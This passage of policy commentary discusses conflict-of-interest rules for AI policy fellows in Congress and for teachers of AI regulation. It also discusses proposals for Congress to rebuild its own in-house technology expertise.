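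Stretton would stop fellows from working on any issue in which their funder has a specific policy interest. If the funder is a foundation that cares about AI policy in general, this could leave an AI fellow with almost nothing to do. A narrower rule would keep fellows away from provisions that affect a company in which a major donor holds shares. Programmes should also name their original donors, as David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics board, has urged.

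The same standard should apply to teachers. A law firm partner who teaches AI regulation may have clients that the rules would bind. Companies can also influence a curriculum when their staff advise on it, and people from Meta and Anthropic advised on one at Berkeley. Students can judge the reading list better if the syllabus names the teacher's relevant clients and funders, as far as confidentiality allows.

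Congress could reduce its dependence on outside money by hiring more experts itself. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) wants it to rebuild the in-house technology think tank it lost in 1995. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico that government offices should ideally have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.
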